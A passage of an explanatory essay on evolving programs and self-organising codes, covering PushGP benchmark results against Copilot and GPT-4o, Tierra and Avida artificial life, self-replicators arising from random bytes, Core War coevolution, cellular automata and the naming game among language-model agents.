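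PushGP solved 22 tasks with lexicase selection and 13 with tournament selection. A task counted as solved if at least one run in a hundred succeeded, and reliability varied widely. Adding an integer to a decimal number worked in 98 runs, but printing the numbers of a simple loop worked in only one. By 2021, the best PushGP results covered 25 tasks and were much more reliable. For example, the number of successful runs for averaging a list of numbers had risen from 16 to 97.

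*PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) introduced 25 tasks from coding websites, seasonal puzzles and university homework, chosen to be harder than the older suite, now known as PSB1. They include scoring a round of bowling and making a given amount of money from the fewest coins. PushGP solved 13 of the tasks, but only three of those in at least half of its runs. Other settings brought the total to at least 18. The success rates are low partly because Helmuth and Kelly left out any task that PushGP already solved more than 60% of the time.

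The solutions are short. After automatic simplification, the smallest solution for each solved task had between 4 and 52 instructions in PSB1 and between 9 and 33 in PSB2.

### The comparison with Copilot

In 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a code-completion tool built on OpenAI's Codex language model. Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf gave Copilot the written descriptions of the benchmark tasks and compared its suggestions with published results for genetic programming (*Choose Your Programming Copilot*, 2021). Hernandez, Saini and colleagues repeated the comparison on PSB2 with new PushGP runs and OpenAI's GPT-4o (*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, 2025).

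| Tasks | Genetic programming | Language model | What the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSB1 (29), 2021 | 25 | Copilot: 24 | Description |
| PSB2 (25), 2021 | 17 | Copilot: 15 | Description |
| PSB2 (25), 2025 | 17 | GPT-4o: 13 | Description |
| PSB2 (25), 2025 | 17 | GPT-4o: 15 | 200 examples |
| PSB2 (25), 2025 | 17 | GPT-4o: 18 | Description and 200 examples |

The near tie of 2021 overstates how well genetic programming did in some ways. Its PSB1 figure pools the results of the systems in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 54 papers, but a programmer would have to choose one of them. A typical paper also made a hundred runs for each task, whereas Copilot was judged on its first suggestion and up to ten alternatives. On the six PSB2 tasks that only genetic programming solved, it succeeded in fewer than 10% of runs.

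Copilot had an advantage too, because its training data probably included some of the tasks. When Sobania and colleagues typed only "Given a number of cents", it completed a description of a similar coin problem and added the code. But it also handled another task after they changed its numbers and steps.

Sobania and colleagues concluded that genetic programming wasn't ready for practical use. A run could take days, while Copilot answered in seconds. The evolved code was often bloated and hard to understand. A programmer also had to supply a hundred or more correct examples, which for a small task takes longer than writing the program. One advantage of genetic programming was that evolved programs could use only the functions in their instruction set, so users could leave out unsafe ones. Copilot solved one task with `eval`, a Python function that runs any text as code and is dangerous with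 unchecked input.

Language models have since moved well ahead. A 2024 re-test cited by Hernandez and colleagues found that Copilot solved 20 of the 25 PSB2 tasks. In their own tests, GPT-4o and PushGP solved similar numbers of tasks, but GPT-4o was much more reliable. Given descriptions and examples, GPT-4o solved the task of finding where a running total first turns negative in all 100 attempts, while PushGP succeeded only once. Of the 12 tasks that both systems solved at least once, GPT-4o was significantly more reliable on ten and PushGP on one. PushGP also solved five tasks that GPT-4o never solved, so together they covered 23. Some of GPT-4o's failures may come from vague descriptions, since Copilot had solved a task it previously failed after Sobania and colleagues explained the symbols in it.

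GPT-4o dates from 2024, so even these figures underestimate current models. Language-model systems now also test candidate programs. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the PSB2 training cases to rank and select a model's programs before the final test.

### Why progress stalled

The number of possible programs grows very quickly with length. Take trees with 10 functions of two arguments each. Such a tree has 11 terminals, and there are 16,796 ways to arrange its branches. With 4 functions and 4 terminals to choose from, the number of trees is

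16,796 × 4¹⁰ × 4¹¹ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶.

Checking all the trees would take over 200,000 years at 10,000 trees a second, the top speed of AutoML-Zero on one processor core. Adding an eleventh function multiplies the number of trees by 56.

Evolution can find a working program without testing every possible one. Helmuth and Spector calculated that there are over 7 billion five-instruction programs to test for the task of adding an integer to a decimal number. The evolutionary system PushGP nearly always solved this task, producing at most 200,000 programs per run. The number of possible programs becomes a serious obstacle when the score gives the search too little guidance.

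Researchers describe this guidance using a *fitness landscape*, in which each program is a place, programs one change apart are neighbours, and fitness is height. The search can climb to a solution if a series of small improvements leads there. In a rugged landscape, neighbouring programs differ greatly in fitness, and many peaks fall short of a solution. Programs tend to have rugged landscapes because the effect of an instruction depends on the ones around it, as Friedberg and Cramer had already found.

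The choice of score can affect whether evolution finds a working program. One PSB1 task requires printing a text with a fixed number of words on each line. PushGP never solved it when the only score was the number of character edits between the output and the correct text. It succeeded after Helmuth and Spector added scores for the number of line breaks and the number of words per line.

Yes-or-no answers give less information about whether a program is correct, because with only two possible answers a program can easily be right for the wrong reasons. In one such task, a program has to decide whether one word contains all the letters of another. Fourteen runs produced programs that passed every training case, but none of those programs passed the held-out test.

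The time it takes to evaluate programs limits how many a search can try. For PSB2, Helmuth and Kelly recommended limiting each run to 60 million program executions, enough to test 300,000 programs on 200 examples each. At the speeds they measured, a full run would take from about eight hours to more than two and a half days, depending on the task. AutoML-Zero's main experiment used 10,000 processes. If each tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, together they could test around 10¹³ in five days, tens of millions of times as many as a PSB2 run.

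Real and colleagues needed this speed because useful algorithms were rare. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10⁷ was acceptable, and for other easy tasks as few as one in 10¹². They shrank the images, abandoned weak candidates early, and avoided retesting programs that behaved the same as earlier ones. Fewer such shortcuts work for large software, since a single test of a whole application can take minutes.

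Genetic programming also lacked prior knowledge of code. A standard run begins with random programs and has to rediscover how a loop and a counter work together. Human programmers and language models start with such patterns. Codex, for example, had trained on 159 gigabytes of code. Seeding Schmidt and Lipson's search with even a little relevant knowledge cut the time for the double pendulum by about four fifths. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, avoids the problem by starting from a program that people have written.

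### Where are the self-programming machines?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviewed the field in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018). He observed that nobody evolves non-trivial software from scratch without human intervention. After considering several explanations, he concluded that the computation required is too great for current methods. To show the scale of natural evolution, he cited an estimate that all life on Earth has about 10²² times the computing capacity of the supercomputer Tianhe-2, if the processing of DNA is treated as computation.

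Koza's survey gives this explanation some support, since human-competitive results became more intricate as computers became faster. The comparison with nature gives weaker support. Evolution on Earth had no particular organism as its target, so its total computation is a poor guide to how much a search for a particular program would need. Computation also seems to be only part of the explanation, because Schmidt and Lipson's search found the law of a double pendulum in less than two days on 32 cores, while many PushGP runs of similar length failed at homework exercises.

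However, computation might have mattered more than the benchmark comparisons suggest. Hernandez and colleagues point out that a fair test would give genetic programming as much computation as it took to train and use the language model. They didn't run that test, which would show whether a much longer search can make up for the lack of prior knowledge.

In 2018, Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham asked in The Conversation why so few people outside the field used evolutionary computation after some 60 years of research. He blamed simplified research problems, code that is hard to explain, and tools that are hard to use. Researchers studying vehicle routes, for instance, often measure distances in straight lines and ignore one-way streets, breakdowns and drivers' rest periods. Kendall thought evolutionary computation could handle such complications if someone defined the problem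 properly.

The ST5 antenna fits Kendall's first explanation well. The team worked on a real requirement and changed the score when the requirement changed. The antenna also shows that an unexplained design is less of a problem when engineers can build and measure it. But Kendall's reasons mainly explain why people don't adopt working methods. Better tools and more realistic problems wouldn't have helped PushGP with the benchmark tasks it couldn't solve at all.

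The successful programs were all small, and a computer could score each one quickly and exactly. The rediscovered neural network had 14 instructions, and Schmidt and Lipson's laws each fit on a line. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* notes that evolved solutions rival human designs in areas such as rocket control, but tend to be limited in complexity. The benchmark results mostly fit this pattern too. Three of the four PSB2 tasks with the shortest known solutions had the highest success rates. Evolution solved the fourth, a calculation of how much snow lies on the ground, in only 4 runs out of 100, so a short solution isn't always easy to find.

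An exact score is also much easier to get for some problems than for others. The antenna team could score a design without knowing what a good antenna looked like, because the simulator calculated its performance. Schmidt and Lipson could compare formulas with measured motion. In general programming, someone usually has to work out the correct outputs first. Helmuth and Kelly could offer a million examples for most tasks because they had already written correct programs to produce them. No such program exists for a new payroll system or text editor, and deciding what it should output is a large part of the work.

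## How do programs arise where nobody scores them?

The self-copying programs in artificial life have no assigned task, so nobody has to work out the correct outputs. The experimenter usually writes the first program, and the rest descend from it.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started Tierra with a single program written by hand. This *ancestor* had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. It ran in a block of memory, which Ray called the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray simulated the computer, partly because he worried that machine code evolving on a real one might turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate.

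Ray also designed a machine language that would tolerate mutation. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. Programs mark places in their code with patterns of two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110, the opposite pattern. The ancestor uses these markers to reproduce:

1. It searches for 1111, which marks its beginning, and 1110, which marks its end.
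2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of memory of that size.
3. It calls its copy procedure, marked 1100, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a simulated processor of its own. The parent then starts on the next copy.

Tierra's operating system gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. A program can write only in its own memory, but it can read and execute the code of others. When the total memory is 80% full, a routine called the *reaper* starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and failed instructions move a program forward, so faulty programs tend to be removed first, then old ones.

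Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error. It also flips random bits throughout the soup at a lower rate and occasionally makes an instruction give a slightly wrong result.

One such error produced a parasite. If a flipped bit changes the copy procedure's marker from 1100 to 1110, it matches the end marker. The program then measures its own length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, which don't include the copy procedure. The resulting short program can't reproduce alone, but when it calls for a copy procedure, the search continues into the surrounding memory. If an ancestor is within a few hundred instructions, the short program runs the ancestor's procedure instead. It uses its own processor time, so it harms its host only by competing with it, but it has a big advantage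 because it has much less to copy. Once parasites outnumber hosts, many of them are too far from a host for their calls to succeed, so the reaper removes them and the hosts recover.

Ray found several further types, some of which appeared in response to earlier ones:

| Program | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copy procedure |
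| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Coexists with the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Intercepts jumps between two social programs |

When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, control passes to code that loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, instead of returning to the parasite. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. In later experiments that favoured small programs, replicators that needed no host shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight.

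Ray had planned none of these relationships, but his settings influenced which programs did well. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short ones reproduce faster. Ray could cancel or reverse this advantage by giving longer programs more time.

### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created the next major system, Avida, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami calls Tierra a proof of concept and says he wanted a system he could experiment on, as biologists do with bacteria. Avida's programs also copy themselves without anyone scoring the copies, but they can earn extra processor time by performing tasks the researcher has chosen. This puts Avida between Tierra and genetic programming.

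*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used these rewards to study how a complicated function evolves. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Copying required 15 of the instructions, and the other 35 were filler. Every new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so the population never grew.

The programs could read strings of 32 bits and earn rewards for nine logic functions. Their only logic instruction was `nand`, which returns 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The hardest function was EQU, which returns 1 wherever two strings have the same bit. It takes at least five uses of `nand`, for example:

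```
c = nand(a, b)
d = nand(a, c)
e = nand(b, c)
f = nand(d, e)     1 where a and b differ
g = nand(f, f)     1 where a and b are equal
```

An evolved program also needs instructions to read the inputs, move values around and output the result. The shortest EQU program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

Performing NOT or NAND doubled the processor time a program received, and harder functions earned larger rewards, up to a factor of 32 for EQU. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed both NOT (2) and AND (4) ran eight times as fast. In the listing above, the first line computes NAND, the first four lines together compute XOR (16), and the last line computes NOT. The rewards for simpler functions therefore applied to several parts of EQU.

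Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The second row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, so no single function or pair was essential. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. The result in the last row is much clearer, especially since those populations tried more programs on average than the fully rewarded ones (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million).

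Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good answer for biology, but the objection still matters for program synthesis, because someone had to choose rewards that led towards the goal. Cramer's control runs sometimes found multiplication without partial credit, in a language that made it easy.

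The researchers could also trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th mutated step from the original ancestor. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU had disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it in the successful program, EQU disappeared. Offspring selection, which accepts only children that are better than their parents, would have rejected that mutation.

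### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra and Avida start with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes to see whether self-copying programs would appear on their own.

The main experiments used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and most of the rest do nothing. The instructions move two pointers, add or subtract 1, repeat a loop, and copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's.

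In each round, or *epoch*, the system pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a single 128-byte string. It runs this string for at most 8,192 steps and cuts it in half again. The code can overwrite any part of the string, including itself, so both programs may come out changed. Nobody adds programs, removes them or scores them. A self-replicator S can spread by writing itself over whatever program F it meets:

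S + F → S + S.

Replicators can be hard to recognise because they may copy only part of a program or need several steps. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore looked for signs of a takeover in the whole soup, using the measure

H − C/n,

where H is the entropy of the individual bytes (how varied they are, in bits), C is the size of the soup in bits after compression, and n is its number of bytes. Random bytes have an H of 8 and hardly compress, so the result is about 0. If all programs are copies of one another and contain 64 different bytes, H is 6 and C/n is close to 0, so the result is about 6.

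In 1,000 runs with a small background mutation rate, 40% showed a takeover within about 16,000 epochs. The controls tested where the replicators had come from:

| Starting soup | Length | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |

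The short runs show that the initial bytes rarely contained a successful replicator. Some soups may have started with a replicator that another program destroyed, since even the hand-written one took over only 22% of the time. If accidental replicators take over as often, about 14 soups in 1,000 had one at the start, far fewer than the 400 that eventually showed a takeover. The last row shows that replicators can arise without mutation, just from programs repeatedly rewriting themselves and each other, although higher mutation rates generally produced replicators sooner.

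Whether replicators take over depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, another simple language, they took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all runs. A single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and about 500 programs in a random soup of 131,072 begin with that byte. Replicators also arose among 16-byte programs for a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor. The first ones copied themselves through the processor's stack, and later ones that used its memory-copying instructions usually replaced them.

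No replicators arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. The shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it was 60 bytes long. They tried a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but still found none after billions of executions. In both versions, a hand-written replicator often took over when they added it to the soup, so the difficulty was getting the first one. They think the length of the shortest replicator is important but probably not the only factor. Another might be that SUBLEQ has no copying instruction, so its programs have to copy by using subtractions.

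### Selection by opponents

In Tierra, a program's success depends on its neighbours, and a host that does well among ancestors may do badly among parasites. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* studies this effect in Avida, where a parasite infects a host by performing one of the logic functions that the host uses to gain resources. The parasite then takes some of the host's processor time.

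*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) turned such competition into a search method for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write small programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. A warrior can overwrite its opponent's code with an instruction that stops any process reaching it, and the last warrior still running wins. Some warriors scatter these instructions through memory, some look for the opponent first, and some copy themselves to many places.

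The system starts with one warrior and evolves a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and mutates existing ones. To keep the search varied, the system sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind.

A written rule still scores each warrior, but the score depends on the warrior's opponents. In a battle of N warriors, the system distributes N points evenly over time, and the surviving warriors share each portion equally. If one of two warriors fails halfway through, it gets 0.5 points. The other gets 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, for a total of 1.5.

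In a preliminary experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors, but a single specialist defeated or tied with 27.9% on average. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt defeated 1.7%.

The researchers then made 96 runs of the full method, each starting from a different human-written warrior. Over the rounds, the evolved warriors did better against human-written warriors they had not faced during the search, and one of the strongest defeated about 80% of them. Training against more of the earlier winners also reduced cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There were 77% fewer of these cycles with ten previous winners than with one.

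Warriors from different runs also became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, although their source code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak and only visible when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. They compare it to convergent evolution in biology, where unrelated species evolve similar traits.

### Is any of this open-ended?

*Open-ended* evolution keeps producing new forms instead of settling on a final one. Ray claimed that evolution in Tierra was open-ended. He wanted programs to evolve structures and processes that their creator had not designed or foreseen, and the parasites and cheaters meet that standard. It is harder to show that Tierra would keep producing new forms like these.

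Ray's long runs suggest that evolved programs might not keep growing. When processor time favoured neither short nor long programs, the common lengths stayed in the 80s for hundreds of millions of executed instructions or more. They then jumped to between about 400 and 800 instructions, and no population later settled at much greater lengths. Two populations died out after their programs grew beyond that range. Ray suspected that copying errors were the cause, because he had left the mutation rate unchanged. At his usual rates, a program of 1,000 instructions gets 0.4 to 1 error per copy on average. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions, but bloat in genetic programming shows that programs can get longer without gaining any new ability.

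Ray also argued that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity because it can express any computation. SUBLEQ is a counterexample to that inference. It can also express any computation, and a self-replicator can be written in it, but none ever arose in the random soups.

Channon and Damper (2000) argue in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* that a written score can't produce lasting novelty because it selects only for what someone has specified. They cite researchers who tried and failed to evolve schooling in artificial fish, and who concluded that writing a score for schooling could be as hard as designing the behaviour by hand. Channon and Damper think new behaviour has to come from interactions between the organisms. In one system they describe, simulated organisms split into two roles that nobody had specified: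 farmers, who stayed in one food area, and nomads, who moved between two areas with the seasons.

This argument is persuasive about where goals come from, but written rewards can do more than it implies. Avida's populations evolved the EQU function only when simpler functions were also rewarded, and they found many different ways of computing it. Removing the score doesn't guarantee continued progress. Channon and Damper built a world without a score and reported that its results fell short of their goal.

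A program in Avida can earn no further reward once it performs all nine functions. Digital Red Queen slows down because each new winner joins a growing list of opponents and so changes the score less than the one before. Kumar and colleagues therefore expected some convergence within a run, but they did not expect the convergence between runs.

The language model might also limit novelty by returning to the same program structures. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a structure that had already appeared. Ordinary subtree mutation didn't show comparable repetition. This repetition can't simply explain the Core War results, where behaviour converged between runs but code did not.

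Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity their soups could produce and whether anyone could guide them towards more complex functions. So far, the abilities that evolved in Tierra and these soups have mostly helped the programs copy themselves. Ray quotes a warning from Peter Cariani, who studied emergence in machines, that devices which evolve their own criteria "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes". Avida's programs did perform logic functions that people had chosen, but only because Lenski and colleagues rewarded each one.

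## How do self-organising systems arrive at their own codes?

In Avida, Lenski and colleagues decided in advance which outputs counted as which logic function. A type of neural network, rows of simple cells, and groups of communicating agents can all form coding schemes without such a decision.

### Kohonen's self-organising map

The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced the *self-organising map* in the 1980s. It is a row or grid of units, each of which stores as many numbers (its weights) as an input has. The weights usually start out random. For each input, the system finds the *winner*, the unit whose weights are closest to the input, and then updates the units by the rule

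w ← w + ηh(x − w).

Here w stands for a unit's weights and x for the input, so x − w is the gap between them. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap an update can close. The factor h is 1 for the winner, smaller for its neighbours, and close to 0 for distant units.

Suppose a row of five units takes single numbers as input. The next input is 10, η is 0.5, and h is 0.5 for the winner's direct neighbours and 0 for units further away. Unit 3 wins because its weight, 9, is closest to 10.

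| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 6 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| h | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight after | 6 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

For unit 2, the rule gives 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4. Units 2 and 4 matched the input badly and moved only because they sit next to the winner. The update reduced the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights from 19 to 13.

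Over many inputs, such updates tend to sort the row so that neighbouring units respond to similar numbers. A unit's position then works as a code, with one end of the row standing for low numbers and the other for high ones. Which end gets the low numbers depends on the starting weights and the order of the inputs. If only the winner moved, the units would still specialise, but their positions would not indicate which numbers they respond to.

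The same rule works for inputs with several numbers, such as the red, green and blue values of a colour. On a flat grid, most similar colours then end up near each other, but some don't, because colours vary in three ways and the grid has only two directions.

### Signals in a row of cells

In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das used a genetic algorithm to find a rule that makes a ring of 149 cells, each in state 0 or 1, agree on which state most of them started in. All cells change at the same time and follow the same rule, a table that gives a cell's next state for each of the 128 possible patterns of the cell and its three neighbours on either side. Within 298 steps, the whole ring has to become 1 if more than half of the cells started as 1, and 0 otherwise.

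An ordinary program can count the 1s, but the cells have no counter or leader, and each one responds to only seven cells. The obvious rule, in which every cell takes the majority state of those seven, never solved the task in the tests. It produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s that then stop changing, much like the patches in the black and white grid.

The genetic algorithm evolved populations of 100 tables for 100 generations. Its fitness function counted how many of 100 starting rows a table classified correctly, with no credit for partly correct results. Of 300 runs, 11 produced rules that gave almost the same answer for every row. Another 280 produced rules that expanded any long enough block of one state and otherwise defaulted to the other. The remaining nine produced rules that sent signals along the ring.

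Crutchfield and colleagues then tested the rules on 10,000 random rows at a time. These were harder than the rows used in the search because most had nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of seven cells | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evolved, expands blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Evolved, sends signals | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The signalling rule behaves much like one that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand to study reliable computation. The hand-designed rule is more accurate, at about 82% on 149 cells. A later search by Juillé and Pollack, which also adapted the starting rows to better distinguish between candidates, found a rule that reached 86.3%.

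The best signalling rule from the 300 runs first turns the row into blocks of 1s (black) and 0s (white). A boundary with black on its left and white on its right stays where it is. At a boundary with white on its left and black on its right, a checkerboard of alternating cells opens up and spreads by one cell per step in each direction. Suppose the ring has settled into one white block of 64 cells and one black block of 85. Ignoring the width of the boundaries, the rule proceeds as follows:

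1. The checkerboard's left edge moves through the white block and its right edge through the black block.
2. After 64 steps, the left edge reaches the stationary boundary at the far end of the white block. The right edge still has 21 black cells to cross.
3. The collision creates a new boundary, which moves right at three cells per step and leaves black behind it.
4. This boundary is 128 cells behind the checkerboard's right edge and gains two cells per step. It catches up after another 64 steps, both boundaries disappear, and the ring is black.

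If the white block had been larger, the right edge would have arrived first and started a fast boundary moving left, leaving white behind it. Both edges move at the same speed, so their order of arrival shows which block is larger.

With more blocks, the ring settles many such contests in parallel, and a boundary's position can store a result for later. In one case that Crutchfield and colleagues worked through, a white block of length W competes with a black block of length B between two stationary boundaries. The contest leaves one stationary boundary, 2(B − W) cells to the right of where the checkerboard began, and this shift affects the next contest, between larger blocks.

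The researchers had to work out this code afterwards, since the table's 128 entries contain nothing about boundaries or speeds. They identified the regular patterns (white, black and checkerboard) and built a filter that blanks them out, leaving only the boundaries visible. They then recorded the speed of each type of boundary and the result of each collision.

To test this interpretation, they built a model that didn't use the table. Its only inputs were how often each boundary type occurred once the blocks had formed, the boundaries' speeds and the results of collisions. It predicted an accuracy of 77.5%, which matched the measured figure. For an ancestor of the rule it predicted 74.7%, but the measured accuracy was 69.1%, partly because the ancestor also produced a long-lasting pattern that was missing from the model. The good match for the final rule is strong evidence that the boundaries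 perform the computation, but the model doesn't explain how the first few steps produce the blocks, which is where some errors arise. In one row with 48% 1s, the black blocks covered 65 cells after eight steps and the white ones only 44, so the signals gave the wrong answer.

The code also developed in stages. The checkerboard already appeared in an ancestor from generation 8, but it had no use there, since accuracy stayed the same when the researchers changed the table to suppress it. By generation 17, suppressing it reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. In the next generation, the boundary with black on its left stopped drifting, which made the contest fair to both colours, and accuracy rose to 69.1%.

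Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no single two-state rule can classify rows of every length correctly. A perfect rule would have to remove a lone 1 from a long row of 0s, so at some step a pattern with at least one 1 must turn into all 0s. We can build a row from many copies of this pattern and a solid block of 1s just long enough to give the 1s a majority of one. In the next step, the copies lose their 1s and the solid block stays as it is, except for a few cells where the two parts meet. With enough copies, the row loses more 1s than those cells can add, so the 1s are now in the minority. The rule would have to turn this new row into all 0s, but the original row had a majority of 1s and should end as all 1s.

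*Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Marcovici, 2011) reports that rules involving chance can't solve the task for all ring sizes either. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fukś, 1997) shows that two rules used one after the other can solve it. Crutchfield and colleagues point out that this requires a central controller to count the steps and switch rules.

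### The naming game

In the *naming game*, agents have to agree on a word for an object. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) traces the game to a 1995 paper by Luc Steels. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues studied a minimal version in which each agent starts with an empty list of words for the object. In each round, a random speaker says a random word from its list to a random hearer, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the hearer adds it to its list. If the hearer does have it, the round succeeds and both agents delete all their other words.

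A run with three agents might go like this:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | dax (new) | Failure | dax | dax | empty |
| 2 | C to B | wup (new) | Failure | dax | dax, wup | wup |
| 3 | B to A | wup | Failure | dax, wup | dax, wup | wup |
| 4 | C to A | wup | Success | wup | dax, wup | wup |
| 5 | A to B | wup | Success | wup | wup | wup |

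If B had said "dax" in game 3, A would have recognised it, and both would have kept only "dax". The outcome depends on chance, but the agents are certain to agree eventually. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time, which would leave everyone with only that word. This takes 2(N − 1) games with N agents, or four games here. If such a sequence has probability at least p > 0 from any state, the chance that the agents still disagree after k stretches of this length is at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

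In simulations with 1,000 agents, the number of different words peaked at about 500 on average before the agents settled on one. The number of games needed for agreement grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents. A population a hundred times larger therefore needs about a thousand times as many games in total, or ten times as many per agent.

### Conventions among language models

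Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. Agents were paired at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten, shown in random order. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five games but didn't mention a wider population.

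All four models tested reached a shared letter, three of them within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Populations of 200 agents also agreed. Some letters won far more often than others, so Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M to find out why. The following results compare the agents' first choices, made without any memory, with the outcomes of 40 runs per model:

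| Model | First choices that were M | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |

None of the models showed a statistically significant preference in its first choice. The evidence of group bias is clear for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

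For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias to how agents responded to their earlier games. After a successful first game, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a failed one it nearly always switched. This left the two letters about equally common in the second game. In the third, an agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, but in the reverse case, an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, so more games with M succeeded, which made it more common still.

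The individual agents did have a bias, but only in how they responded to certain histories, so a test with an empty memory couldn't reveal it. Even testing agents on their second game would have been misleading, because Llama 3.1 leaned slightly towards Q at that point.

The bias also affected how many agents it took to overturn an established convention by always using the other letter. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one such agent was enough to overturn Q, but overturning M took six. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any such agents. Claude populations of 24 needed five to overturn either letter, which again suggests little or no bias.

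In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) question whether the conventions emerged spontaneously. They argue that agreement is almost automatic when players delete all other words after a success, and that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. The first argument applies more to the classic game than to the language models, which had only a record of recent games. However, the models behaved much as if they had deleted the unsuccessful letter.

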